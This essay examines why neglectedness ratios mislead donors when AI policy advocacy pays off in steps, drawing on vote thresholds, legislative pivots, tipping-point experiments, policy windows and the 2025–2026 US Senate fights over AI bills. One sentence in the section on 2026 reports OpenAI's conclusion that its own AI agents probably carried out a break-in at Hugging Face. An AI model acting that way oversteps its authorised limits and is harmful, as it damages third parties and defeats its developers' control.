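# Threshold effects and lumpy returns in AI policy advocacy

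## How neglectedness ratios work and what a step does to them

A threshold effect occurs when an outcome changes only once support or effort reaches a certain level. These effects are common in lawmaking, where a bill that needs 51 votes fails whether it gets 12 or 50. Policy advocacy, the work of persuading lawmakers and officials to adopt a measure, therefore tends to have lumpy returns, meaning that its results come in large, separate steps rather than in proportion to the effort.

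Campaigners are used to returns that come in steps, but such returns make it awkward to compare advocacy with quite different ways of spending the same money. Donors who worry about very large harms from AI can fund technical alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, or catastrophic-risk governance, which covers work on laws, standards and institutions that would prevent such harms. One popular guide to where a donation would do more good is the neglectedness ratio, which compares the resources already going to each cause. The reasoning is that if one cause has a tenth of the other's money, an extra dollar probably does more there. The ratio comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and labour do the most good, and people in that movement disagree about whether it still works when returns come in steps.

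### The three-factor formula

The ratio is one factor in a larger formula, usually called ITN for importance, tractability and neglectedness. According to *ITN framework*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, Holden Karnofsky developed the idea around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a grant-making project, and the Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours uses Cotton-Barratt's form but calls importance "scale" and tractability "solvability".

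In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, scale is the good that solving the whole problem would do. Solvability is the fraction of the problem that a doubling of resources would solve, and neglectedness depends on how many people or dollars the problem already has. Arepo (2017), in *Against neglectedness*, a critique posted under a pseudonym, writes the same definitions out as ratios:

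- Scale = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- Solvability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage growth in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage growth in resources ÷ each person or dollar added

Multiplying the three factors cancels the middle terms and leaves the good done per extra person or dollar. Suppose solving 1% of a problem does $2 million worth of good, a 10% increase in resources solves 1% of it, and the problem currently receives $5 million. A 10% increase then costs $500,000 and does $2 million of good, so an extra dollar does about $4 of good.

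Arepo objects that the formula is empty because its extra terms cancel, leaving only "good done per dollar". Cotton-Barratt (2016), in the talk *Prospecting for Gold*, concedes that the factorisation is "mathematically trivial" but argues that people can interpret and measure the pieces more easily than the whole. That seems a fair defence, but the formula alone still can't settle where money should go. The answer depends on the estimates, above all the estimate of solvability, which someone who looks only at a neglectedness ratio skips.

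### The logarithm behind the ratio

Call the scale of a problem S, its tractability T and the resources spent on it R. Suppose that the total good done is

S × T × ln(R)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The good done by one more dollar is the slope of that curve:

S × T / R

A cause with a tenth of the resources then offers ten times the return, other things equal. "Other things" here means S and T.

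When returns are logarithmic, each doubling of resources adds the same benefit, whatever the starting amount. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, a chapter of its career guide, compares a problem that receives $1 billion a year with one that receives $10 billion. Doubling the money might solve 10% of either problem, but it would cost $1 billion for the first and $10 billion for the second, so the same progress would be ten times cheaper on the first.

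The assumption that a 1% increase in resources solves the same share of a problem at every level of spending holds only if good done grows logarithmically with resources. Otherwise T changes as R changes, and a tenfold gap in resources no longer means a tenfold gap in returns. If good done grows with the square root of resources, a cause with a tenth of the money offers only about 3.2 times the return. If it grows in a straight line, the return is the same at any level of spending and the ratio is uninformative. There is some evidence for the square-root case. In an essay proposing a "law of logarithmic returns", Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the number of all contributors. The relationship was logarithmic in mature fields and closer to a square root in young ones, though Cotton-Barratt doubts how well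 a count of contributors measures progress.

80,000 Hours argues that returns diminish, meaning each further unit of resources adds less than the one before, because people take the best opportunities first. It thinks that returns "most likely diminish logarithmically", though its career guide says they could diminish faster, or slightly slower. The guide also says that increasing returns, where each further unit adds more than the one before, sometimes occur inside organisations or on issues with fewer than 100 people working on them. Casual users of the ratio tend to forget 80,000 Hours' condition that neglect is a good sign only if other people have neglected the problem for bad reasons. If they looked at it and found nothing useful to fund, a low R is a reason for a donor to stay away.

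Others have tried to loosen the assumption. According to the *ITN framework* entry, William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder replaced neglectedness in 2022 with leverage, a factor that describes how the work already done on a problem affects the value of more work. Leverage can handle constant and increasing returns, but using it requires finding out which kind of returns applies, which a quick ratio avoids.

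### Concave curves, S-curves and steps

The marginal return is the extra good done by the next unit of money or work. The average return is the total good done by a block of spending, divided by its cost. On a graph with spending along the bottom and total good done up the side, the marginal return is the slope of the curve at the point a cause has reached. The average return on everything spent so far is the slope of a straight line from the origin to that point.

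A concave curve, which rises fast and then flattens, shows diminishing returns. The marginal return is highest at the first dollar and falls from there. The average return falls too, but it stays above the marginal return because it includes the earlier dollars, which achieved more. Mass vaccination in poor countries is an example of this gap. Cotton-Barratt notes that it was probably the best use of money in global health 15 to 20 years before his talk, and that the Gates Foundation then funded much of it. The average return on vaccination spending therefore looks very high, but a new donor has to fund something less cost-effective.

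A convex curve bends upwards, showing increasing returns. An S-curve starts convex and ends concave. On the convex part, the marginal return rises with spending and exceeds the average return. The marginal return peaks where the curve is steepest and then falls, but the average return keeps rising until the two are equal, then falls too. If two causes differ only in funding and both are on the convex part, the next dollar achieves more in the better-funded one, so the neglectedness ratio ranks them in the wrong order.

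A step is the extreme case, where the curve is flat at zero, jumps at the threshold and is flat again. The marginal return is zero except at the threshold, where one unit of money appears to do all the good. The average return is zero below the threshold, peaks at it, and then falls as people add money that achieves nothing more. Arepo calls problems roughly like this "clustered value problems", because they yield little or no good until the last part is done, and gives the elimination of an infectious disease as an example. Arepo would measure their scale using the average percentage of the problem solved, because otherwise the last percentage point would look absurdly valuable and the rest worthless.

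A neglectedness ratio compares the resources already devoted to two causes. A donor needs to know how much more each cause would achieve with additional resources, which depends on the shape of the curve relating resources to results.

### A bill that needs 51 votes

Suppose a bill needs 51 votes in a chamber of 100, and winning each vote costs advocates $100,000 in briefings, coalition work and campaigning in the member's district. Passing the bill then costs $5.1 million. If advocates spend only $4 million, they win 40 votes and the bill fails. Suppose also that the law would do $51 million worth of good, that a near miss would do none, and that everyone knows the vote count.

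For comparison, a research programme on the same risk has already received $8 million. Its returns are logarithmic and its next dollar does $5 of good, so S × T, in the notation above, is $40 million. A donor who relies on the neglectedness ratio assumes that the bill has the same S × T and differs only in how much money it has received.

| Spent on the bill so far | Votes won | Return per dollar that the ratio implies | Real return per dollar on the next $100,000 | Average return per dollar on all the money still needed |
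|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | Unlimited | $0 | $10 |
| $4 million | 40 | $10 | $0 | About $46 |
| $5 million | 50 | $8 | $510 | $510 |
| $5.1 million | 51 | About $7.80 | $0 | Nothing left to buy |

When the bill has no funding, the ratio divides by zero and the bill looks infinitely attractive. 80,000 Hours guards against this by assuming that any problem receives at least $1 million unless a thorough search shows otherwise. Even with that floor, the implied return is $40 per dollar, eight times what the research offers. A donor with $100,000 who follows the ratio pays for one of the 51 votes needed, and the money is wasted if nobody else contributes. A donor with $5.1 million does well to follow it, because the money would do $51 million of good, compared with about $20 million in research.

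At $4 million the bill has half the resources of the research programme, so the ratio implies that the next dollar does twice as much good if it goes to the bill. A donor with $500,000 and no partners would be wrong to follow it. The money would raise the count to 45 votes and the bill would fail, while the same gift to research would do about $2.4 million of good. A donor with $1.1 million should give it all to the bill, which would produce the full $51 million of good, ten times what research would return. The ratio is two to one for both donors because it doesn't account for the size of the gift relative to the funding gap.

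At $5.1 million the law has passed, so another dollar would achieve nothing. But the ratio has barely changed since $5 million and is still about 1.6 to one in the bill's favour.

The last column of the table explains much of the confusion about who deserves credit in such campaigns. Over the whole effort, each dollar does $10 of good on average, and Arepo argues for treating clustered problems this way, counting every unit of work equally. That average is the right figure for someone deciding whether to start. Once others have spent $4 million, that money is gone whatever happens next, so the relevant figure becomes the return on the remaining $1.1 million, which is about $46 per dollar.

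The full formula works better for the bill than the bare ratio does, if someone re-estimates solvability at each level of spending. Even then, a small change in starting spending can move solvability from zero to 100%. Doubling $2.5 million gives $5 million, which buys 50 votes and no law, so solvability is zero. Doubling $2.55 million gives $5.1 million, which is enough to pass the bill, so solvability is 100%. A comment under *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* raised the same difficulty with a drug that costs a known $1 billion to create, where solvability rises with funding. T is then no longer a stable feature of the problem, so a comparison that holds T fixed while R varies is unreliable.

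The step distorts the ratio mostly because the toy case assumes that everyone knows the count, so the chance of success is always either zero or one. Cotton-Barratt's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) also starts with a problem on which effort achieves nothing until it reaches some amount D, and everything once it does, but argues that uncertainty about D makes expected progress rise more smoothly with effort. The essay mentions political lobbying as a possible case. 80,000 Hours' scoring allows for this uncertainty because it treats a 10% chance of solving a whole problem like a certain 10% reduction.

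Comparisons between catastrophic-risk governance and technical alignment research depend heavily on whether their returns curves have the same shape. A donor who applies a funding ratio to them is assuming a shape for each, usually without noticing. Cotton-Barratt expects logarithmic returns in fields made up of many disparate problems, with research as the model case, though this does not hold at the very start or end of a field. He includes lobbying for a range of related policy changes, so a broad programme of AI bills might qualify even though a single bill would not. Alignment research could be the lumpier of the two, however. Arepo's first example of a clustered value problem is safe AI design, on the supposition that an almost correct design might still end in disaster.

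## How majorities, coalitions and policy windows produce steps

The example of a bill that needed 51 votes assumed a single chamber, a single vote and a fixed amount of effort to win over each member. A real federal bill in the United States must get past several groups in turn, any of which can stop it. Members also watch one another before they commit, and winning them over takes far more effort in some years than in others.

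### Who decides at each stage

A bill normally starts in a committee. The chair decides whether to hold a markup, where members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full chamber. The House of Representatives can then pass the bill by a simple majority, which is 218 votes if all 435 members vote. In the Senate, opponents can filibuster, or prolong debate indefinitely, so most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to vote for cloture, which ends the debate. The two chambers must agree on one text before it goes to the president. Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes.

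The pivotal actor at each stage is the legislator or official whose consent decides whether the measure passes. Keith Krehbiel's 1998 book *Pivotal Politics* is the best-known attempt to identify this person. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business's page on the book, Krehbiel argues that the decisive vote is the one that ends a filibuster or overrides a veto, rather than the one that gives a bill a simple majority.

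The model orders legislators from left to right by the policy they most prefer. *Introduction to the American Political Process*, a set of MIT lecture slides (Magazinnik, 2020), gives the order of moves. The median legislator proposes a bill or accepts existing policy. The filibuster pivot, whose vote completes the three-fifths majority needed for cloture, then decides whether debate ends. The president signs or vetoes the bill. After a veto, the legislator whose vote completes a two-thirds majority decides whether the bill still becomes law.

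Suppose the president sits well to the right. A bill to move policy left needs the support of the 60th senator from the left, and then of either the president or the 67th senator. A bill to move policy right needs 60 votes counted from the right, so the 41st senator from the left is decisive. Any existing policy between the positions of the 41st and 67th senators therefore stays where it is, even if most of the chamber wants to change it. Krehbiel calls this range the gridlock interval.

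The model also predicts how far policy can move. In an example that leaves out the president, senators sit on a scale from 0 to 100, with the median at 50 and the 60th senator at 60. A senator accepts any bill that is closer to their own position than existing policy is. If existing policy is at 62, the senator at 60 will accept a bill as low as 58, a shift of four points. If it is at 68, the same senator will accept a bill at 52, a shift of 16 points. If it is at 55, no leftward bill passes.

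Suppose existing policy stays at 62 and advocates campaign for one fixed text at 52. The pivotal senator prefers that text only if he or she sits below the midpoint, 57. Moving the pivotal position from 60 to 58 therefore achieves nothing, but moving it from 58 to 56 passes the bill. If the sponsors are willing to rewrite the bill, the first shift also helps, because the best text they can pass goes from 58 to 54. So the step is sharpest for campaigners who will accept only one text. Rewriting doesn't help when existing policy is inside the gridlock interval.

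Krehbiel wanted to explain why Congress so often fails to act and why the laws it does pass usually have large bipartisan majorities. A recent law on permits for energy and infrastructure projects fits this pattern. The Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance it on 9 November 2026, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The reading notes in adambrown.info's *Krehbiel pivotal politics* add the prediction that a new president brings a brief burst of change, after which most changes are small.

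Magazinnik lists what the theory leaves out, including parties, interest groups and any dimension of disagreement beyond left and right. The last omission matters for AI because the three Senate bills described in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) came from two Republicans, Kennedy and Josh Hawley, and from Bernie Sanders, an independent on the left. Someone who counts votes from left to right could be badly wrong about which senator is pivotal.

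The model also has no committee chair who can hold a bill back. A rival theory, by Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins, gives the majority party the power to keep bills off the agenda. In September 2026 the Senate's main AI safety talks stopped before a committee vote. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, report that Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had not agreed on a bill, which ruled out a markup before the November election.

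Other routes through Congress have different thresholds. Kennedy tried to pass his bill, which would require a shutdown switch on advanced AI models, by unanimous consent, which skips the usual votes but fails if anyone objects. Rand Paul objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). In December, backers of three bills to restrict sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China wanted to attach them to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that House and Senate leaders had already approved, and that the backers still needed only the consent of Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee.

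### Why successive stages multiply

When a bill has to clear several stages and the outcomes are independent, its chance of becoming law is the product of its chances at each stage. Suppose a bill has a 0.2 chance of clearing each of three stages, the committee, the Senate floor and the president. Its chance of becoming law is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or less than 1%. If advocates raise the chance at each stage to 0.4, the overall chance rises to 0.064, so doubling the chance at every stage makes the law eight times as likely.

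The increasing returns are visible when advocates work on one stage at a time. Doubling the chance of success in committee raises the bill's chance of becoming law from 0.008 to 0.016. Doubling it on the Senate floor as well raises that to 0.032, and doubling the chance that the president signs raises it to 0.064. The gains are 0.008, 0.016 and 0.032, each twice the one before. If each stage costs the same to influence, a donor who stops after the committee gets the smallest gain per dollar.

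Spending can have increasing returns overall even if it has diminishing returns at each stage. Suppose the chance of success at each stage grows in proportion to *x*^*a*, where *x* is the money spent there. With three stages and equal spending on each, the chances multiply, so the chance of a law grows in proportion to *x*^(3*a*). Returns therefore increase whenever *a* is greater than one-third. If the chance at each stage grows with the square root of spending, for example, quadrupling the budget doubles each chance and makes the law eight times as likely. This growth must level off as the chances approach 1, so the full curve is S-shaped.

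Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. If all three outcomes depend on whether the president wants the bill, the chance of a law is 0.2, not 0.008, and doubling the president's willingness only doubles that chance. Stages in real legislatures seem to be linked. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes how a Utah bill on AI transparency cleared a state House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to the majority leader that it was "categorically opposed". The White House has no vote in Utah, but its view seems to have affected a stage that only state senators formally decide.

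Because the chances multiply, the same improvement also helps a bill most at its weakest stage. If the three chances are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, the bill's overall chance is 0.064. Adding 0.1 to the weak stage doubles that to 0.128, while adding 0.1 to either strong stage raises it only to 0.072. Advocates may prefer to work on the strong stages, where progress is visible, but doing so improves the bill's chance only slightly.

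### Joining because others have joined

A cascade of support can produce a step even without a formal majority rule. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed a model in which each person joins a collective action once a certain number of others have. In his example, 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99 for joining a riot. The person with a threshold of 0 starts, the person with a threshold of 1 joins, and the riot grows until all 100 are in it.

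If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, one person riots and nobody follows. The two crowds have almost the same average willingness to riot, so they would look nearly identical in an opinion poll. Thomas Schelling's *Micromotives and Macrobehavior*, from the same year, includes less violent examples, such as a seminar that people keep attending only while enough others do.

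Legislators plausibly have thresholds too, because backing an unfamiliar bill is riskier for the third sponsor than for the thirtieth. In the earlier example, every vote cost $100,000. If support cascades, the early votes could cost much more than that and the last ones almost nothing. A campaign that has looked stuck for a long time might then have already paid most of its costs.

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) provides the best experimental evidence that such tipping points exist. The researchers recruited 194 people online and put them into 10 groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it. Partners earned money if they typed the same name and lost money otherwise. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added a committed minority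 of confederates who kept proposing a different name whatever their partners did.

In the five groups where the committed minority was smaller than 25%, an average of only 6% of the other participants were using the new name by the final round. In each of the other five groups, the minority made up 25% to 31% and most of the remaining participants switched. The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%. In one matched pair of groups, the minority failed in one group and succeeded in the other, which had one more confederate.

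These results fitted a simple model in which people remember roughly their last dozen interactions and choose the name that would have earned them the most in those interactions. Centola and colleagues warn that the 25% threshold is not universal. Their subjects had strong financial reasons to match their partners and no attachment to any name, whereas people outside a laboratory often care about the behaviour they are asked to give up.

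Other work supports the warning. The review *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) found estimates of the critical mass ranging from 3.5% to 40%. Using a mathematical model, Iacopini, Petri and colleagues found in *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021) that the critical mass can be very small when people seldom change their views, and that it depends on the size of the groups in which they meet. *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions* (2024) reports simulations in which longer memories raise the critical mass.

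The experiment's 25% figure therefore doesn't imply that support for a bill will grow rapidly once 25 senators back it. Senators answer to voters and party leaders, and they gain nothing just from matching a colleague. The experiment does make it credible that support can stay low under steady pressure and then change quickly when the pressure increases slightly.

### The Senate vote of July 2025

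On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from President Trump's budget bill. The House had passed the bill with the moratorium in May, by 215 votes to 214. Cheddar's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban* reports that the leaders of both chambers and the White House at first supported the moratorium. The sequence of events makes this a less clear example of a cascade than the swing from that support to a 99 to 1 defeat suggests.

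Republicans were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that avoids the filibuster but limits a bill to budget matters, so Cruz tied the moratorium to federal money. The Senate version would have barred states that regulated AI from a new $500 million AI infrastructure fund, according to Insurance Journal (2025). This gave opponents a new argument, and campaign groups warned that states could lose their share of a $42 billion broadband programme, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025).

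Opposition outside the Senate had been growing for weeks. More than 260 state lawmakers wrote to Congress against the moratorium, according to MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill*. A majority of Republican governors sent their own letter, the Nashville radio station WPLN reported. Cheddar also names children's safety groups and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, as opponents.

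Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, was the provision's loudest critic in her party. Shortly before the vote, she and Cruz agreed on a weaker version. Andrews, in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*, describes it as a five-year pause with exceptions for laws on children's online safety and on people's images and likenesses, and says it had momentum. Campaigners objected that Tennessee would lose its protections for children and artists through a loophole in it. On Monday 30 June, Blackburn withdrew from the deal and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell on an amendment to delete the moratorium. Cruz dropped the compromise and voted for deletion, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. The vote took place at about 4:30 the next morning.

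Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so if all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted to delete the moratorium, only four Republicans had to join them to reach 51 votes. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) attributes the result to a small rebellion, a slim majority and a united opposition. Republican leaders could also hardly risk losing votes on the whole budget bill over a side issue. The bill later passed 51 to 50 on Vice President Vance's tie-breaking vote, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*.

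Reporters disagreed about how quickly the moratorium lost support. News From The States (2025) wrote that it had become less and less popular since its introduction, while StateScoop's *Senate kills off proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement* (2025) reported that it "lost virtually all support before a vote". Both accounts could be right if private opposition grew over weeks and public positions changed in one night. The letters show opposition growing gradually. The sudden shift began when Blackburn changed sides, which probably showed other Republicans that the provision would lose.

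The 99 votes are a poor measure of how many senators opposed the moratorium. Once deletion had a majority, a senator who liked the provision gained nothing by defending it on the record. Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point in *AI moratorium stripped from BBB* and argues that the decisive work was to "peel off a few Republicans". He adds that Thom Tillis, who cast the only vote against deletion, was opposing every amendment on principle. Party leaders may also have told members to give up the fight, which would partly explain the apparent cascade. The public record doesn't settle this, because nobody has published a count of where senators stood that Monday afternoon.

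The case is encouraging for advocates about how quickly an outcome can change, but less so about whether the same method could pass a law. Opponents of the moratorium needed to break up a narrow majority on one provision, and existing state law stayed in place when they did. Supporters of a new federal AI law have to assemble a majority at every stage, and Mowshowitz says passing a bill takes a very different coalition. Federal efforts to override state AI laws also resumed in later bills.

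### Policy windows and long periods of stillness

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why the same proposal can go nowhere for years and then pass in months. Kingdon based it on 247 interviews with people who worked on federal health and transport policy in the late 1970s. He described three streams that flow largely independently of one another:

- In the problem stream, officials come to see some condition as a problem, often because of a disaster or a change in a statistic.
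- In the policy stream, specialists draft, criticise and revise proposals, many of which wait years for a problem to attach themselves to.
- In the politics stream, elections, the public mood and organised interests change what officials are willing to do.

A policy window is a limited period in which a measure can pass with much less effort than usual. In Kingdon's account, a window opens when the problem or politics stream changes. A policy entrepreneur, someone who has invested time and reputation in a proposal, then uses the opening to join the problem, policy and politics streams. Some windows are predictable, such as elections and annual budgets. Windows close when attention moves on, when officials feel they have dealt with the problem or when the people in office change.

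In the earlier example, a policy window would lower the price of a vote. At $100,000 each, 60 votes cost $6 million. If an accident opens a window and cuts the price to $40,000, they cost $2.4 million. Advocates with $3 million would fail in an ordinary year but succeed during the window, which is one reason to keep some money in reserve.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones found a similar pattern across whole areas of policy. Their theory of punctuated equilibrium, set out in a 1993 book, holds that policy barely changes for long periods and then shifts sharply. Officials can attend to only a few issues at once. The rest stay with small circles of specialists who keep things much as they are. When an issue reaches the top of the agenda, new participants get involved, and each change makes further change more likely.

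A 1998 paper by Jones, Baumgartner and James True presented the budget data. They took federal spending authority from 1947 to 1995, adjusted it for inflation, divided it into categories and calculated each category's yearly percentage change. The changes formed a tall, narrow peak close to zero, with fewer moderate changes and far more very large ones than in a bell curve, which is roughly the shape that many small, independent influences would produce. Later studies found the same pattern in other countries, and found it more extreme in budgets than in earlier steps such as hearings. This suggests that obstacles on the way to a decision hold change back until it comes in bursts.

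This is good evidence that policy as a whole is lumpy, but weaker evidence about advocacy. Wars and recessions also move budgets, so spending in a category can jump without any campaign behind it. The shape of the distribution also doesn't show when the next large change will come.

### What opened and what passed in 2026

Most of the conditions for a policy window were present in the second half of 2026. In July, OpenAI concluded that its own AI agents had probably carried out that month's break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By autumn, many heads of AI companies were saying that governments could play a crucial part in supervising AI development, according to *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, an Associated Press report on WPXI. In a September poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of Americans said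 that AI was developing too fast.

*Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported that members had introduced dozens of AI bills in the two chambers. But specialists and sponsors had not settled on one. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by Senate negotiators that would override state AI laws, give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. The Associated Press found in December that lawmakers still disagreed about overriding state laws and had no clear consensus on the core of a federal law.

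The timing was also unhelpful. In mid-September, only two months after the break-in, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the window before the midterm elections was "essentially shut". On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that relies largely on voluntary measures, such as internal and external auditors. The accord might serve as a first draft of later rules. It might also close the window early by letting officials feel that they have dealt with the problem, as Kingdon describes. Both readings fit what had happened by December.

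Then Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms. NDTV Profit (2026) reports an exit poll in which two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. It also counts 43 cities that voted to restrict data centres. The table shows how far the main measures had come by early December.

| Measure | Furthest point reached | Binding? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy's shutdown-switch bill | Blocked by one senator on 16 September | No | Anews |
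| Cruz and Klobuchar's safety bill | No agreed text by 29 September | No | Everett and Gold |
| White House accord | Signed on 29 September | No | WPXI |
| City limits on data centres | Approved by voters in November | Yes, locally | NDTV Profit |
| Three chip-export bills | Cleared for the defence bill on 3 December | Not until the defence bill becomes law | Eastland |

Trump did sign one relevant federal law, the permitting bill, on 3 December. The law requires new data centres to plan either to pay for the extra electricity they need or to build their own supply (Neenan 2026, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*). This requirement addresses a public complaint about AI, but it does nothing to reduce catastrophic risk, and the law also aims to get projects such as data centres built faster. The public concern that opened the policy window was broad,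 and Congress acted first on the part that both parties already wanted to fix.

The chip bills fit Kingdon's account more closely, because a problem, a finished text and a bill that was certain to advance came together within a few weeks. In late 2025 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had led a successful effort to remove a similar measure from the defence bill. In November 2026 a scandal over the company's links to China drew attention to chip exports just as Congress was finishing the next defence bill. Congress added the three chip bills, which had been in preparation for months, with few changes.

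No such combination had formed around a law on frontier AI safety, and the election removed only some of the obstacles. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the incoming Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. If every Democrat votes for a safety bill, it needs four Republican senators for cloture. If Trump vetoes it, an override needs 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. The pivotal vote could therefore belong to a fairly moderate Republican or, if there is a veto, to one well inside the party's mainstream.

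## The case that steps make neglectedness ratios misleading

Several writers on effective altruism argue that the shortcuts its donors use to compare causes work for bed nets but fail for campaigns to change laws and institutions, where results come in steps. These writers mostly share the movement's aim of doing as much good as possible with limited money.

### Predicting the next dollar from the last one

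Côté and Steuwer (2022) give the most detailed version of this argument in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*. They criticise "myopic marginalism", a procedure they attribute to global poverty charity evaluators such as GiveWell. The evaluator first estimates a charity's past rate of return. The crude way is to divide all the good the charity has done by everything it has spent, which gives the average return. With records over time, the evaluator can instead divide the latest change in benefits by the latest change in costs, which gives the return on the last dollar. The evaluator then predicts that further dollars will do about as well, until the charity has all the money it can put to good use.

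This is easy to do, because charities keep accounts and evaluators already have studies of what the spending achieved. It works for bed nets, since one more net does roughly what the previous one did. But it assumes that a small change in spending never makes a large difference to the benefits. Côté and Steuwer argue this assumption is false for many efforts to change oppressive customs or political and economic institutions.

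One of their examples is footbinding in China. Drawing on work by Gerry Mackie, they describe it as a trap in which each family did best to follow the custom as long as others did, although everyone would have been better off if all had stopped. Footbinding lasted a thousand years, then ended within a generation once a large enough minority gave it up.

Suppose, in a toy model with invented numbers, that there are 100 families and that binding a daughter's feet does 3 units of harm. Leaving them unbound harms her marriage prospects by 5 units multiplied by the share of families that still bind. The first family to stop therefore raises the harm to its daughter from 3 units to 4.95. After campaigners have persuaded 10 families, total harm has risen from 300 to 315, so to an evaluator the campaign appears to be making things worse. Once 40 families have stopped, however, stopping does only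 2.95 units of harm to the next family's daughter, while binding does 3. That family stops too, the rest follow, and the harm falls to zero.

An evaluator who extrapolates from the first 10 families would therefore reject the campaign, no matter how much good it would do at full size. Côté and Steuwer compare this to using an instrument that accurately measures the effects of one kind of programme but almost always misses those of another. A low reading for the second kind is weak evidence that it does less good.

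The same thing happens with the bill that needed 51 votes. After advocates have spent $4 million, there is still no law, so the past return is zero and the procedure predicts zero for the next dollar, even if a donor has the missing $1.1 million. Once the law has passed, the procedure overestimates the return on the next dollar, because the last vote did a great deal of good but another dollar would do none.

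Côté and Steuwer criticize the use of past returns, which is a different shortcut from the neglectedness ratio. The two can give opposite advice. At $4 million, the ratio implied a return of $10 per dollar from the bill, while past returns implied a return of zero. But both shortcuts assume that returns follow a smooth curve, and neither accounts for whether the donor can give enough to reach the threshold.

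### Two farmers and the Shapley value

To show what should replace the procedure, Côté and Steuwer imagine a farmer, Mnemosyne, who has to move a lump of hardened magma before she can till her land. She can't lift it alone, but she can with her wife, Scathach. Mnemosyne, who is there first, adds nothing, and Scathach, who arrives second, adds the whole lift. If Mnemosyne concluded that the first worker is useless, she would never hire anyone to clear the rest of the field.

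The Shapley value avoids this mistake by crediting each contributor with the amount the total rises when they join, averaged over every order in which the contributors could arrive.

| Order of arrival | Mnemosyne adds | Scathach adds |
|---|---|---|
| Mnemosyne, then Scathach | 0 | 1 |
| Scathach, then Mnemosyne | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Each farmer gets credit for half a lump. The more familiar measure is counterfactual impact, which Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, defines as the value of the world with a person minus its value without that person. By that measure, each farmer gets credit for a whole lump, because it would not have moved without her. The credits then add up to two lumps, though the farmers moved only one. Sempere prefers the Shapley value when several people contribute, as they do here.

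The Shapley value can also help Mnemosyne decide how many workers to hire for each remaining lump. One worker can't lift a lump, two can lift it for a share of half a lump each, and a third would reduce each share to a third, so hiring two achieves the most per worker. For the bill, suppose 51 donors give $100,000 each and the law does $51 million of good. Each donor's Shapley value is $1 million, or $10 per dollar donated, which is the average return on the whole campaign.

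Mnemosyne can do this calculation because she knows that a lump takes two people. Campaigners against an entrenched custom usually don't know how many people they must persuade, and Côté and Steuwer think this makes the calculation impossible in practice. Suppose the law still does $51 million of good and 100 donors might each give $100,000, but nobody knows how many of those gifts it would take. If it takes 10, a group of exactly that size does $51 of good per dollar. The figure falls to $10 if it takes 51 gifts and to $5.10 if it takes all 100, and the donors achieve nothing if it takes 101.

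Past cases don't narrow the range much. Only China practised footbinding, so campaigners there had no earlier success to learn from. Even where comparable cases exist, the tipping point may depend on local attitudes, and people can reasonably disagree about which cases are similar enough. Côté and Steuwer allow an exception for projects such as a water treatment plant, where engineers can estimate the fixed cost and the benefits grow smoothly once the plant is running. A bill in Congress falls between footbinding and the plant, because the rules set how many votes it needs but there are no published figures for what it costs to win them.

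Like the average return, the Shapley value is a poor guide for a donor who arrives late. If 50 of the 51 donors have already given, the last donor's share of the credit is still $1 million, but the entire $51 million would be lost if that donor didn't give.

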